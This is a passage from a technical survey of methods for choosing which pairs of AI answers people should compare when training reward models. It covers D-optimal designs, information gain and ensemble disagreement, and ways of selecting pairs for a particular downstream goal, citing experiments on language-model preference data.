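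The best way to divide comparisons among three answers with equally spaced scores depends on how far apart the scores are. If the scores are nearly equal, the D-optimal design compares all three pairs equally often. As the scores spread out, it compares the best answer with the worst less often. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz test, once the gap between neighboring scores reaches 1.06, where each answer beats the next one 74% of the time, the design drops that pair and compares only the middle answer with each of the other two.

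*Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* (Graßhoff and Schwabe, 2008) solves small cases like this exactly and shows that the structure of the best design changes substantially with the parameters. It instead proposes maximin efficient designs, which maximize efficiency in the worst case. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) proves that a D-optimal design with the fewest possible distinct pairs is always a chain. When the scores are known, the best chain compares each item with the next one in the ranking, so it can't be built without knowing the ranking. If the scores are very far apart, dividing labels equally among all pairs takes 1.5 times as many labels as the best chain for three items, and twice as many for four.

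Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022) extended these results to more items in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*. Their algorithm finds locally D-optimal designs numerically, including for choices among more than two options. In their simulations, as the items' strengths spread out, using all comparisons equally often became less efficient and the optimal design used fewer different comparisons. They also examined two real datasets, and in both, the original study's choice of comparisons was less efficient than using every possible comparison equally often.

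Glickman and Jensen (2005), in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, designed their method for tournaments, where organizers usually know something about the players beforehand. It starts with a probability distribution over the players' strengths and picks the set of pairings with the largest expected information gain. It then updates the distribution with the results and pairs the players again. They used simulated data to compare the method with random pairings and with a system used in chess tournaments. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) groups it with other adaptive schemes that match items of similar strength.

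Teachers who grade essays by comparing them face the same problem. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) tested several selection rules on simulated comparisons. When noise was low to moderate, a rule that picks the pair with the most uncertain preference recovered the ranking best. This fits the argument that near-ties are most useful when every item has a separate score. At the highest noise levels, a rule that picks pairs based on how well comparing them is expected to separate the items did better.

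A language model can produce an unlimited number of answers, and scoring each one separately would not help a reward model score new ones. The reward model has to generalize from the answers' features, so how much it learns from a preference label depends partly on how much the two answers differ in those features.

### Searching a large pool

Finding the D-optimal set of pairs is hard even when the weights are known. The value of a pair depends on which others the developer buys, and a pool of a few thousand pairs has far too many subsets to check. Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, use a greedy algorithm, which adds one pair at a time and always takes the one that most increases the logarithm of the determinant. Including the predicted choice rate, that increase is

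gain = log(1 + p × (1 − p) × xᵀA⁻¹x)

where A is the information collected so far, plus a small starting amount that represents prior knowledge. The term xᵀA⁻¹x is the variance of the pair's predicted reward gap.

In the example with accuracy and politeness, suppose the developer starts with a variance of 100 on each weight and still uses the guesses of 2 and 1 to predict choices. The greedy algorithm first picks a trade-off pair, with a gain of 4.84. A second trade-off pair would add only 0.69, because the first has already reduced the uncertainty in that direction. An accuracy pair would add 2.24 and a paraphrase pair 0.01, so the algorithm picks the accuracy pair next. These two picks are the same combination that came out best in the table.

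The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the best set of pairs, but it always achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in the score, because a pair never adds more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller part of that set. Guo and colleagues reused calculations that different pairs share, which cut the time to search more than 100 million pairs with 400 features from over ten days to under an hour. They approximated the Bradley-Terry model with a linear one, which removes p × (1 − p) from the formula, so their method doesn't account for how predictable the choice is.

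Shen and colleagues use a different shortcut, which starts by assuming that the developer will label the whole pool. They calculate how fast the determinant would change if each pair counted slightly less, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This ranks the pairs by p × (1 − p) × xᵀA⁻¹x, where A is now the information from the entire pool. The method needs only one pass and ranks unusual differences above common ones. But two nearly identical pairs get nearly identical scores, so both can enter the batch, whereas the greedy algorithm would lower the second pair's score after choosing the first.

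### Eight selection methods on three language models

A modern reward model is a neural network whose last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features learned by the earlier layers. Shen and colleagues use these features in the formulas above to choose pairs, then retrain the entire network on the new labels. Each round of training changes the features, so the information matrix is only an approximation.

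They compared eight ways of choosing pairs and define these seven:

| Method | What it selects |
|---|---|
| D-opt | The batch with the largest determinant of the information matrix, using predicted choice rates |
| Past-aware D-opt | The same, counting the information from earlier labels |
| det(XtX) | The largest determinant from feature differences alone, ignoring choice rates |
| Entropy | Pairs with predictions closest to 50/50 |
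| Maxdiff | Pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps |
| Coreset | A small set that would train nearly the same model as the full pool |
| BatchBALD | The batch with the largest expected information gain, which requires a Bayesian model |

In a toy problem with two features, D-opt chose varied points and used many of them as anchors, often comparing several points with the same anchor. Entropy mostly compared points with similar rewards, while Maxdiff compared the extremes with many other points.

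The main experiments used prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets and answers from three small open models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. In each round, the team drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, which gave 22,500 pairs of answers to the same prompt. Each method then picked 125 to 1,000 pairs to be labeled from a random 20,000 of these. Existing reward models labeled the pairs instead of people. The team then checked how well the new reward model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt, and how good its top-ranked answer was.

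Both versions of D-opt did better than the other methods on both measures, and their results varied less between runs. Two of the other methods each use only half of the D-opt formula. Entropy leaves out how much the answers differ, and det(XtX) leaves out how predictable the choice is. D-opt beat both, so each factor seems to contribute something. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped the D-opt methods, but there was no clear trend for the rest. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes because the reward model was a small network that took precomputed summaries of the text as input. A developer who retrains a full language model as the reward model would need far more compute to use small batches.

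In a second set of experiments, the methods could also pair answers to different prompts. This generally made the labels more useful for every method, and Entropy gained the most. The two factors may explain why. Two answers to the same prompt with nearly equal scores may be close to paraphrases, whereas answers to different prompts can have equal scores and still differ in many features. The near-ties Entropy picks across prompts are therefore more like the trade-off pairs in the example.

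It is unclear whether people could label comparisons between answers to different prompts. A reward model scores every answer on one scale, so it can compare a good poem with a good explanation of tax law, but a labeler may find that comparison meaningless. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing across prompts requires a common scale, and that what a reward model learns on one prompt may not transfer to another. Standard DPO could not use these labels, because the term that depends on the prompt cancels only when both answers share the same prompt.

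The simulated labels also limit the main result. They come from a reward model, so they contain none of the errors people make when they get tired or misread a long answer, and they reflect a single score by construction, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The experiments therefore test whether D-opt finds informative pairs when that assumption holds, which is the most favorable case for it.

### Leaving out the predicted choice rate

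Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, avoid the problem of unknown weights by ignoring choice rates. Their method, Dope, replaces p × (1 − p) with its lowest possible value. That value is the same for every pair, so only the feature differences affect which pairs are chosen. The developer can then compute the whole design before collecting any labels. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) uses a similar matrix without unknown parameters to plan questions.

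Dope handles lists of any length as well as pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues extended the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem to lists and showed that an optimal design never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different lists, where d is the number of features. With 36 features, 666 pairs are enough, however large the pool. The theory assumes that a developer can ask about the same pair repeatedly and get independent answers. With people, it would be safer to ask about several pairs that differ in similar ways.

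Even without choice rates, the design can be much better than random selection. The team gives an extreme case in which only one pair in a pool of L pairs carries information about one of the features. Random selection would give that pair one label in L on average, while the optimal design gives it a substantial share. In a test on 2,000 questions from Anthropic's data, each with two answers, Dope needed 300 labels to reach the ranking quality that random selection reached with 1,000. The team simulated these labels too, using a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the real ones.

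A separate simulation measured how much error omitting the factor adds. It used pairs of answers with 36 features and a budget of 500 labels. One rival design was given the true weights, so it could use the correct choice rates. The others followed Dope for the first 100 to 400 labels, estimated the weights once, and used the estimates to choose the remaining pairs. The table gives the largest squared error in a predicted reward gap and the share of pairs that the final model ranked in the wrong order, averaged over 100 runs.

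| Design | Largest squared error | Pairs misranked |
|---|---|---|
| True weights known | 9.22 | 9.2% |
| Dope, no choice rates | 15.79 | 10.7% |
| Estimate after 400 labels | 19.75 | 10.4% |
| Estimate after 300 labels | 30.52 | 10.3% |
| Estimate after 200 labels | 65.75 | 11.4% |
| Estimate after 100 labels | 100.39 | 14.2% |

Dope, which ignores choice rates, had a largest error 71% higher than the ideal design, which uses their exact values. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, as the team's theory predicts, Dope would need about 70% more labels to match the ideal design. The design that estimated the rates from 100 labels did far worse, with more than six times Dope's error. But designs using the later estimates misranked about as many pairs as Dope or slightly fewer. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that estimating the choice rates isn't worth the added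 complexity.

This seems to contradict the experiments of Shen and colleagues, where D-opt beat the version without choice rates. One difference is that Shen's team updated its estimates after every batch, while the plug-in designs in the table used a single early estimate for the rest of the budget. When 36 weights are fitted to only a hundred labels, they tend to come out too large in magnitude. Many pairs would then appear to have a near-certain winner, and the design would concentrate on the few that didn't.

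The range of reward gaps in the pool probably matters as well. The theory behind Dope assumes that every answer scores between −1 and 1, so no gap exceeds 2 and p × (1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25. Under that assumption, ignoring p × (1 − p) misjudges a pair's value by a factor of at most 2.4. If the pool contains gaps of 5, the factor can reach 38, and even a rough estimate of p × (1 − p) could help the developer avoid pairs with an obvious winner. When nearly all the pairs are close, as they may be with answers from a strong model, the choice rates vary little, and most of the benefit must come from choosing answers that differ.

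## Separating what the model does not know from what people cannot tell

A reward model may predict a choice rate of 50% because it has had too few similar labels to learn which answer people prefer, in which case a new label would help. Or it may have had plenty of labels showing that people split evenly on such pairs, and another would add little. Statisticians call uncertainty that more data would remove epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain aleatoric. D-optimal designs separate the two kinds by tracking how much earlier labels have revealed about each feature. Another approach is to train several reward models on the same labels and check whether their predictions agree.

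### Information gain

Suppose a developer trains an ensemble, a group of ten reward models that each start from a different random point. On pair A, all ten predict that the first answer has a 50% chance of winning. On pair B, five predict 90% and five predict 10%. The average is 50% for both pairs, so a rule that uses only the average can't distinguish them.

Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is, in bits. For a choice with probability p, it is

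h(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0 when the outcome is certain. Information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

information gain = h(average p) − average of h(p)

For pair A, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 0. For pair B, the average prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual prediction has only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits.

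We get the same number by measuring how much a label reduces our uncertainty about which reward models are right. Before the label on pair B, the two halves of the ensemble are equally credible, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the labeler picks the first answer, Bayes' rule raises the credibility of the half that gave that answer a 90% probability from 50% to 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits. The label removes 0.53 bits whichever answer the labeler picks. On pair A, every model gave the label the same probability, so the label doesn't change how credible any of them is.

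In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging experiments by their expected information gain. Computing this gain directly requires updating the model separately for every candidate and every possible label. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues used the equivalence above to compute it from the current model's predictions alone. They named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

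They compared BALD with eight other methods, including random selection, on artificial data, standard classification datasets and three preference tasks. BALD was the best or among the best on every dataset. A rule based only on the entropy of the average prediction did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points, because it favors noisy points. On many of the real datasets it did as well as BALD, probably because they contained little noise. Preference labels contain a lot of noise, and *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between labelers at 60% to 75%.

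### Disagreement as a shortcut

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a simpler rule. The team trained simulated robots and Atari game players on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. An ensemble of three reward models predicted people's choices for ten times as many pairs as the team needed, and people labeled the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The team called this a "crude approximation" and said that choosing pairs by the expected value of the information would be better.

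To test the rule, they compared it with random selection on their robotics tasks and Atari games. Selecting by disagreement made performance worse than random selection on some of them. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, summarize the results by saying that it improved performance on about three quarters of the tasks. A program labeled the clips in these tests and always preferred the one with the higher true reward, so there was no labeler noise for the rule to avoid.

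Disagreement within an ensemble can be defined in more than one way. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) uses votes. If a share v of the ensemble favors the first option, the pair's score is v × (1 − v). Gleave and Irving instead use the variance of the predicted probabilities. The table compares both measures with information gain on four pairs.

| Pair | Half the ensemble predicts | Other half predicts | Average | Vote score | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
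|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | – | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.160 | 0.53 |
| C | 99% | 60% | 79.5% | 0 | 0.038 | 0.21 |
| D | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.12 |

Vote counting gives pair C a score of zero because every model in the ensemble predicts the same winner. But C is more useful to label than D. Half the models give the other answer a 1% chance of being preferred and half give it 40%, so a label favoring that answer would nearly rule out the first half.

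Voting can also easily give a misleading score to pairs like A, because in practice the predictions would never all be exactly 50%. If half were 51% and half 49%, the vote score would be at its maximum of 0.25, while the information gain would be 0.0003 bits. With three reward models, as in Christiano's experiments, a vote can only be unanimous or two to one. Variance has neither problem, and it ranks most pairs much as information gain does, although it puts D slightly ahead of C.

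The benefit varied in later tests on simulated robots. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), choosing queries by disagreement beat choosing them at random whether training began with 25, 50 or 100 labels, but its lead was largest at 50. The paper suggests that 25 labels are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 are enough for a good reward model without any selection. *LEMUR* (2026) reports only a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs, and clip length mattered much more. Christiano and colleagues had also found longer clips more informative per comparison, though less informative per frame.

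### Questions that people can answer

Robotics researchers tried another rule, volume removal, before they came to information gain. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) shrinks a space of possible reward weights after each answer, multiplying the volume of each set of weights by the probability those weights gave to the person's choice. The method asks the question that is expected to remove the most volume. In a driving simulation, it learned the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions this way.

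Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in volume removal. For two options, the expected volume removed is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average prediction. Pairs A and B in the table therefore score the same as a question whose two options are identical, and no question can score higher. Bıyık and colleagues think volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question tended to get stuck on other, more useful ones.

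In one example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 meters per second. Volume removal has the robot split the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody could answer reliably. Information gain penalizes this question because each candidate reward function predicts a choice close to 50/50. It favors questions that the person would find easy, whatever they want, but whose answers the robot can't predict.

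The team first tested this on four simulated tasks with 100 randomly drawn reward functions. Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, especially on early questions, and slightly fewer than with random questions.

They then tested the two methods with people. Fifteen participants used two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot tossing objects into baskets, and 12 worked with a real Fetch robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, and rated how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale.

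- Participants found the information gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005).
- They said more often that they couldn't tell the options apart when volume removal had chosen them. The difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005), but not for the Fetch robot.
- At the end of the two simulations, they preferred the behavior learned from information gain questions (p < 0.05).

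The study with people shows that information gain beats volume removal, but it did not compare either method with random questions, the usual baseline.

Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when the robot should stop asking questions. If each question has a cost, in the same units as the gain, the robot should stop once no remaining question's gain exceeds its cost. For preference labels, this rule would let a developer spend less on a batch of answers that the reward model can already rank.

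The method depends on how accurately it models the human labeler, as the team acknowledges. It infers how hard a comparison is from the reward gap between the two answers. So if the reward models in an ensemble disagree sharply about which of two proofs is better, the method calculates a high information gain even when labelers can't see the flaw in one of them.

When several people have labeled each pair, a developer can at least measure how often they disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four such datasets to train reward models that predict both an average score and the spread around it. That spread describes noise or differences in taste, so a large spread is not a reason to buy more labels.

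### Swiss tournaments on a small budget

In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) compared eight ways of pairing and scoring items when labels are limited. They simulated 100 items with known values and a labeler who could pick a winner or declare a tie, with ties more likely between items closer in value. They scored each method by the correlation between its estimates and the true values. Their own method, Swiss InfoGain, adapts a chess tournament system that pairs players with similar scores in each round. The baseline was a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs.

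With about 550 comparisons, only the full Swiss methods consistently beat the baseline. Methods that compared all 4,950 possible pairs reached a correlation of about 0.96, but Swiss InfoGain still did better. A second experiment varied the budget from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, with 100 runs. The baseline needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain, and counting wins over repeated rounds of all possible pairs needed more than 15,000.

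The size of the saving is unclear. In the first experiment, Swiss InfoGain reportedly used a ninth as many comparisons as a full round of all pairs. In the second, it used just under 2,500 on average, about half a round. The baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be. The published pseudocode fits the Bradley-Terry model in 20 small steps, and by a rough calculation, these steps get less than halfway to the best fit with 550 comparisons.

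Swiss InfoGain scores each pair as p × (1 − p), with p taken from a single set of ratings. Despite the name, this is not information gain as defined above, and pairs A and B would score the same. It is a near-tie rule, and the simulation suits such rules because each item has its own score and the labeler finds a pair difficult only when the two scores are close. The results support pairing similar items when ranking a fixed set with few comparisons. They don't show whether a method can distinguish missing data from an even split, and none of the labels came from people.

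### Ensembles for large models

Training ten copies of a large language model would cost far more than most developers could save on labels. The usual solution is to train one large model, freeze it, and add many small networks, called heads, that turn its features into scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten heads on a frozen two-billion-parameter model, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the same approach with slightly larger heads. It takes the average of their scores as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty.

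*RewardUQ* (2026) compares heads on frozen features with three alternatives:

- An ensemble of adapters, which are small trainable additions to every layer of the model. This lets each member change the features as well as the score.
- Dropout, which switches off a random part of the final features, repeats this many times and treats the results as an ensemble.
- A Bayesian last layer, which has a single linear head and computes a probability distribution over its weights. The most common version, the Laplace approximation, assumes a bell curve around the best estimate.

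The Bayesian last layer uses the same kind of information matrix as a D-optimal design. Computing this matrix is feasible because it covers only the last layer. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the seven-billion-parameter Llama model, which gives a matrix of about 17 million entries. A matrix for all the parameters would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. *RewardUQ* leaves out the predicted choice rates to save computation, as Dope does.

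An ensemble has to be trained carefully for disagreement between its heads to be meaningful. Two heads could make the same prediction for every pair and still give each answer very different scores, because only the gap between two answers' rewards affects the prediction. *RewardUQ* therefore pulls every head's scores towards zero. It also keeps each head close to its own random starting point, so that the heads differ where there are few labels.

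None of the four methods was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, particularly for methods with frozen features, which worked much better on a model already trained on millions of preference pairs than on a general-purpose one. The comparison measured accuracy and how well stated confidence matched the results, but did not use the uncertainty to choose which answers people should compare.

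Information gain is also harder to compute for a neural network than for a robot's reward model with only a few weights. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), information gain is the state of the art for reward models with few parameters, while disagreement remains the most common uncertainty-based method for neural networks.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

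Disagreement can reveal an error only if some members of the ensemble don't make it. Suppose the underlying language model represents long summaries in a way that makes them look better than they are. Every member might then predict a 90% chance that people will prefer a summary they would actually pick 40% of the time. Because the members agree, the information gain is zero, and the method never selects that comparison for labeling, even though the label would correct the mistake. Heads on frozen features are especially prone to shared errors, because if the frozen model gives a sound proof and a flawed one almost the same features, all the heads will score them almost equally.

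Gleave and Irving found signs of this problem. They fine-tuned ensembles of language models on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, giving each member its own randomly initialized final layer and a random half of the data. For each new label, up to a total of 4,096, they drew 16 pairs at random and used the one that a selection rule ranked highest. They tried three rules, which favored the prediction closest to 50/50, the highest variance across the ensemble, and the highest reward predicted by a randomly chosen member. None was significantly better than random selection.

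To find out why, they replaced the human labels with those of a reward model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the true choice rate for every pair. They then checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed more where its predictions were further off. With three members, the correlation was 0.25. With 42, it rose only to 0.36, which explains about 13% of the variation in error. The average predictions were well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities matched how often people made each choice. An ensemble can therefore estimate total uncertainty well even when disagreement among its members is a poor guide to the part that more labels would remove.

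Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. If so, pretraining, which greatly reduces the number of labels needed, also removes the variety that makes an ensemble useful for finding where labels would help. They suggest training several smaller language models from scratch, or perhaps using thousands of ensemble members.

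Another explanation, from Melo and colleagues, is that BALD scores pairs one at a time and so fills a batch with near-duplicates. They tested BALD on the same Reddit data, which has about 14,000 distinct prompts, using an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model. Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct, and BALD again did no better than random selection. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen.

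On Reddit, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out human choices equally well. On news articles, which were not in the training data, it needed 68% fewer, and plain BALD also beat random selection. The saving on Reddit was about the same when the frozen model had 70 or 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Removing either the bonus or the information gain made BAL-PM worse, so the ensemble's disagreement was of some use.

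Duplicates probably don't fully explain Gleave and Irving's result, because drawing 16 random candidates for each label gives few chances to pick the same prompt repeatedly. Both explanations may be partly right. The bonus for variety can also favor nonsensical prompts just because they are unusual.

Even with a perfect estimate of information gain, a developer may not find the labels they most need. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that BALD reduces uncertainty about a model's parameters, which is not the same as reducing uncertainty about the predictions that matter. For example, a label could settle how the reward model scores a kind of answer that the policy never produces.

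## Choosing pairs for the use the labels will be put to

What the developer wants from the labels determines which uncertainty is worth removing. Suppose a prompt has four answers, A, B, C and D, with true scores of 3, 2.9, 0 and −0.1. A developer who wants to rank all four correctly has to determine the order of A and B and the order of C and D. The scores in each of these pairs differ by 0.1, so the better answer wins only 52.5% of the time, and establishing the order with 95% confidence takes about 1,540 labels per pair. A developer who wants only the best answer can skip comparing C with D. If any good answer will do, the developer can stop once it is clear that A and B are better than C and D. That takes roughly ten labels per pair, and choosing B instead of A lowers the score by only 0.1.

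When the labels will be used to train a policy, the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order, because the best policy weights each answer by e^(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO. If the four answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the best policy gives A 50% of the time, B 45%, and C and D about 5% between them. Mixing up C and D would hardly change the policy, but badly underestimating how far A and B are above them would change it much more.

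A D-optimal design makes the estimates of all the reward weights jointly precise, whatever the developer needs them for, so it doesn't directly optimize for any of these goals.

### Getting every preference right

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) start with a pool of prompts that have two answers each. They want a reward model that predicts the preferred answer in every pair, so only the sign of the gap between the two answers' rewards matters. They illustrate this with four pairs and a confidence interval for each gap. The interval for pair 1 is wide but lies entirely above zero, so the developer already knows which answer is better. The interval for pair 2 is narrower but includes zero, so either answer could be better. A G-optimal design would label pairs 1 and 4 because their intervals are the widest, but Zhao and Jun would label pair 2.

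Their design objective divides the uncertainty about each gap by the size of the gap. If s is the standard error of a pair's predicted gap, the two designs compare as follows:

- G-optimal: make the largest s in the pool as small as possible.
- Zhao and Jun: make the largest s / |reward gap| as small as possible.

The true gaps are unknown, so the method works in rounds. It estimates the gaps, drops the pairs whose sign is clear, and computes a new design for the rest. Zhao and Jun also give a simpler greedy rule, which picks the pair with the largest value of

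half the width of the interval − |estimated gap|

An interval from 1 to 5 has a value of 2 − 3 = −1, and an interval from −0.3 to 0.5 has a value of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The greedy rule therefore picks the second pair, although its interval is a fifth as wide.

The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal rule when a few pairs are much harder than the rest. Zhao and Jun analyze d pairs that share no features, where one gap is a small number ε and the others are all 1. A G-optimal rule spreads labels about evenly over all the pairs until the hardest one is settled, so the number of labels grows as d/ε², compared with d + 1/ε² for the greedy rule. For 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the same rough calculation as for answers A and B gives about 195,000 labels for the G-optimal rule and 3,500 for the greedy one. The difference should be smaller when pairs share features, as real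 answers do, because labels on easy pairs then also help with the hard ones.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, using people's previously recorded choices as labels. They trained only a final scoring layer on frozen features from a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, added labels in batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out choices better than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little. Always picking the pair with the smallest estimated gap started slowly but eventually did about as well as the greedy rule. These results make sense because the greedy rule combines the criteria behind the other two methods, and the estimated gaps are too rough early on to guide selection well.

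They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models gave higher average scores to the greedy rule's picks than to those of all five other methods, at each of three labeling budgets. The lead over D-optimal selection was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

A simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features shows how a pure near-tie rule can fail. In 60 easy pairs, the gap was between 0.61 and 1. The other 40 had gaps below 0.1 and were otherwise nearly identical to one another, so labels on them gave information about few of the features. The near-tie rule used its labels on those 40, which left the estimates for many of the easy pairs too uncertain to settle. It did far worse than the other methods, while Zhao and Jun's full design settled the most pairs at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels.

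The theory assumes that no gap is exactly zero, but in practice some will be very close. Ordering two answers with a gap of 0.01 would take about 150,000 labels if labels on other pairs didn't help. A developer using this method should probably set a minimum gap and ignore the order of any two answers closer than that.

### Finding good answers with little regret

Counting the reward lost by a wrong choice avoids this problem, because confusing two nearly equal answers loses almost no reward. Dueling bandits are a family of machine learning problems that use this measure. A learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to keep its regret low, where regret is the total shortfall of the options it picked compared with the best one. *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (2021) applies this to search engines, where the options are ranking methods and regret represents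 the frustration of users who see results from the worse ones.

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, describes two versions of regret. Weak regret is zero if either option is the best one, while strong regret is zero only if both are. The only way to have no strong regret is to compare the best option with itself, which teaches the learner nothing. Some regret is unavoidable, since the learner has to try the alternatives to find out that they are worse. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) cites a lower bound on regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The bound is larger when the alternatives are closer to the best option, because close alternatives add less regret per comparison but take many more comparisons to rule out.

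Regret during learning matters if the people choosing are also the users, as when a chatbot shows a customer two answers and asks which is better. A paid labeler loses nothing by reading a bad answer, so a developer who buys labels should care more about the quality of the model's answers after training. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a separate algorithm for each purpose. The algorithm that only explores may keep trying poor behavior throughout training, but its final policy comes with a guarantee. Whether one algorithm can serve both purposes is an open question.

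*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) chooses pairs to improve the final answers. It measures the suboptimality gap, which is the most reward lost on any prompt by giving the answer the reward model ranks highest instead of the truly best one. At each step, its method, APO, requests a label for the prompt and pair of answers whose predicted difference in reward is most uncertain, given the information matrix from earlier labels.

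The paper gives an example in which choosing prompts at random can fail. There are 1,000 prompts with two answers each, and the better answer always leads by 6.9. On 999 prompts the answers differ only in feature one. On the remaining prompt the better answer is ahead on feature two but slightly behind on feature one. If a developer labels 50 random prompts, there is about a 90% chance that the sample misses the unusual prompt and the better answer wins every time. In that case, the fitted reward model puts all its weight on feature one and picks the wrong answer to the unusual prompt, losing 6.9.

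That is a large loss by their measure, but it averages only 0.007 over all the prompts. The example is a good reason to choose prompts deliberately when one bad answer could do serious harm, but a weak one when a developer cares about average quality.

APO guarantees that, with high probability, the suboptimality gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of labels, so halving that gap takes about four times as many labels. The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry choices and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, although Das and colleagues also extend the method to more general models. The required number of labels is also proportional to the largest possible value of 1/(p × (1 − p)), where p is the choice rate. That value is 9.5 if reward gaps can't exceed 2 and about 150 if they can reach 5, a difference that alone multiplies the required number of labels by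 about 16.

Das and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. A reward model trained on 250 labels chosen by APO was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random labels. A policy trained on 500 APO labels beat one trained on 2,000 random labels 60% of the time. In a second test, which used Anthropic's prompts and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, APO again won 60 to 40. But the team had filled more than half of that test's training pool with close pairs to make careful selection matter. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule later beat five rival methods, including APO, on the Anthropic data.

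Zhao and Jun object that a suboptimality gap of zero requires only that the reward model identifies the best answer, so the model could still confuse the second-best with the third. This doesn't matter to a developer who generates several answers and keeps the top one, but it can matter in reinforcement learning, which uses the scores of all the answers that the policy produces. APO's selection rule also doesn't favor promising answers. It would pick answers C and D for comparison if the difference between their scores were the most uncertain, even when A and B were clearly better than both.

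### Training the best policy

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* judges a choice of pairs by the quality of the final policy. The developer generates many answers to each prompt, chooses which pairs to label before seeing any labels, and then trains the policy on the labeled pairs with DPO. Each policy is scored by its average reward minus the penalty for drift, and the best choice of pairs minimizes the expected gap between the trained policy's score and the highest possible score.

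The paper derives a formula for this loss in two steps. For small errors in the policy's parameters, the loss is proportional to the squared error, but errors count for more in directions that change the policy's behavior more. The errors themselves shrink with the number of labels n and with how much the labeled answers differ. Together these give

loss ≈ (constant / n) × trace(I × Σ⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix I measures how much the features vary among the answers the best policy would give, and Σ is the average outer product of the feature differences in the labeled pairs. If the features are unrelated, the trace divides each feature's variance among the policy's answers by its average squared difference in the labeled pairs, then adds up the results.

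For example, suppose the policy's answers have a variance of 1 in accuracy and 0.04 in politeness, and every available pair differs by one unit in one of the two. If a share q of the labels goes to accuracy pairs, the trace is 1/q + 0.04/(1 − q). A D-optimal design that ignores choice rates would split the labels evenly, for a trace of 2.08. The smallest possible trace is 1.44, when five sixths of the labels go to accuracy. The even split would need 44% more labels to match that, because it measures the weight on politeness more precisely than is useful for this policy.

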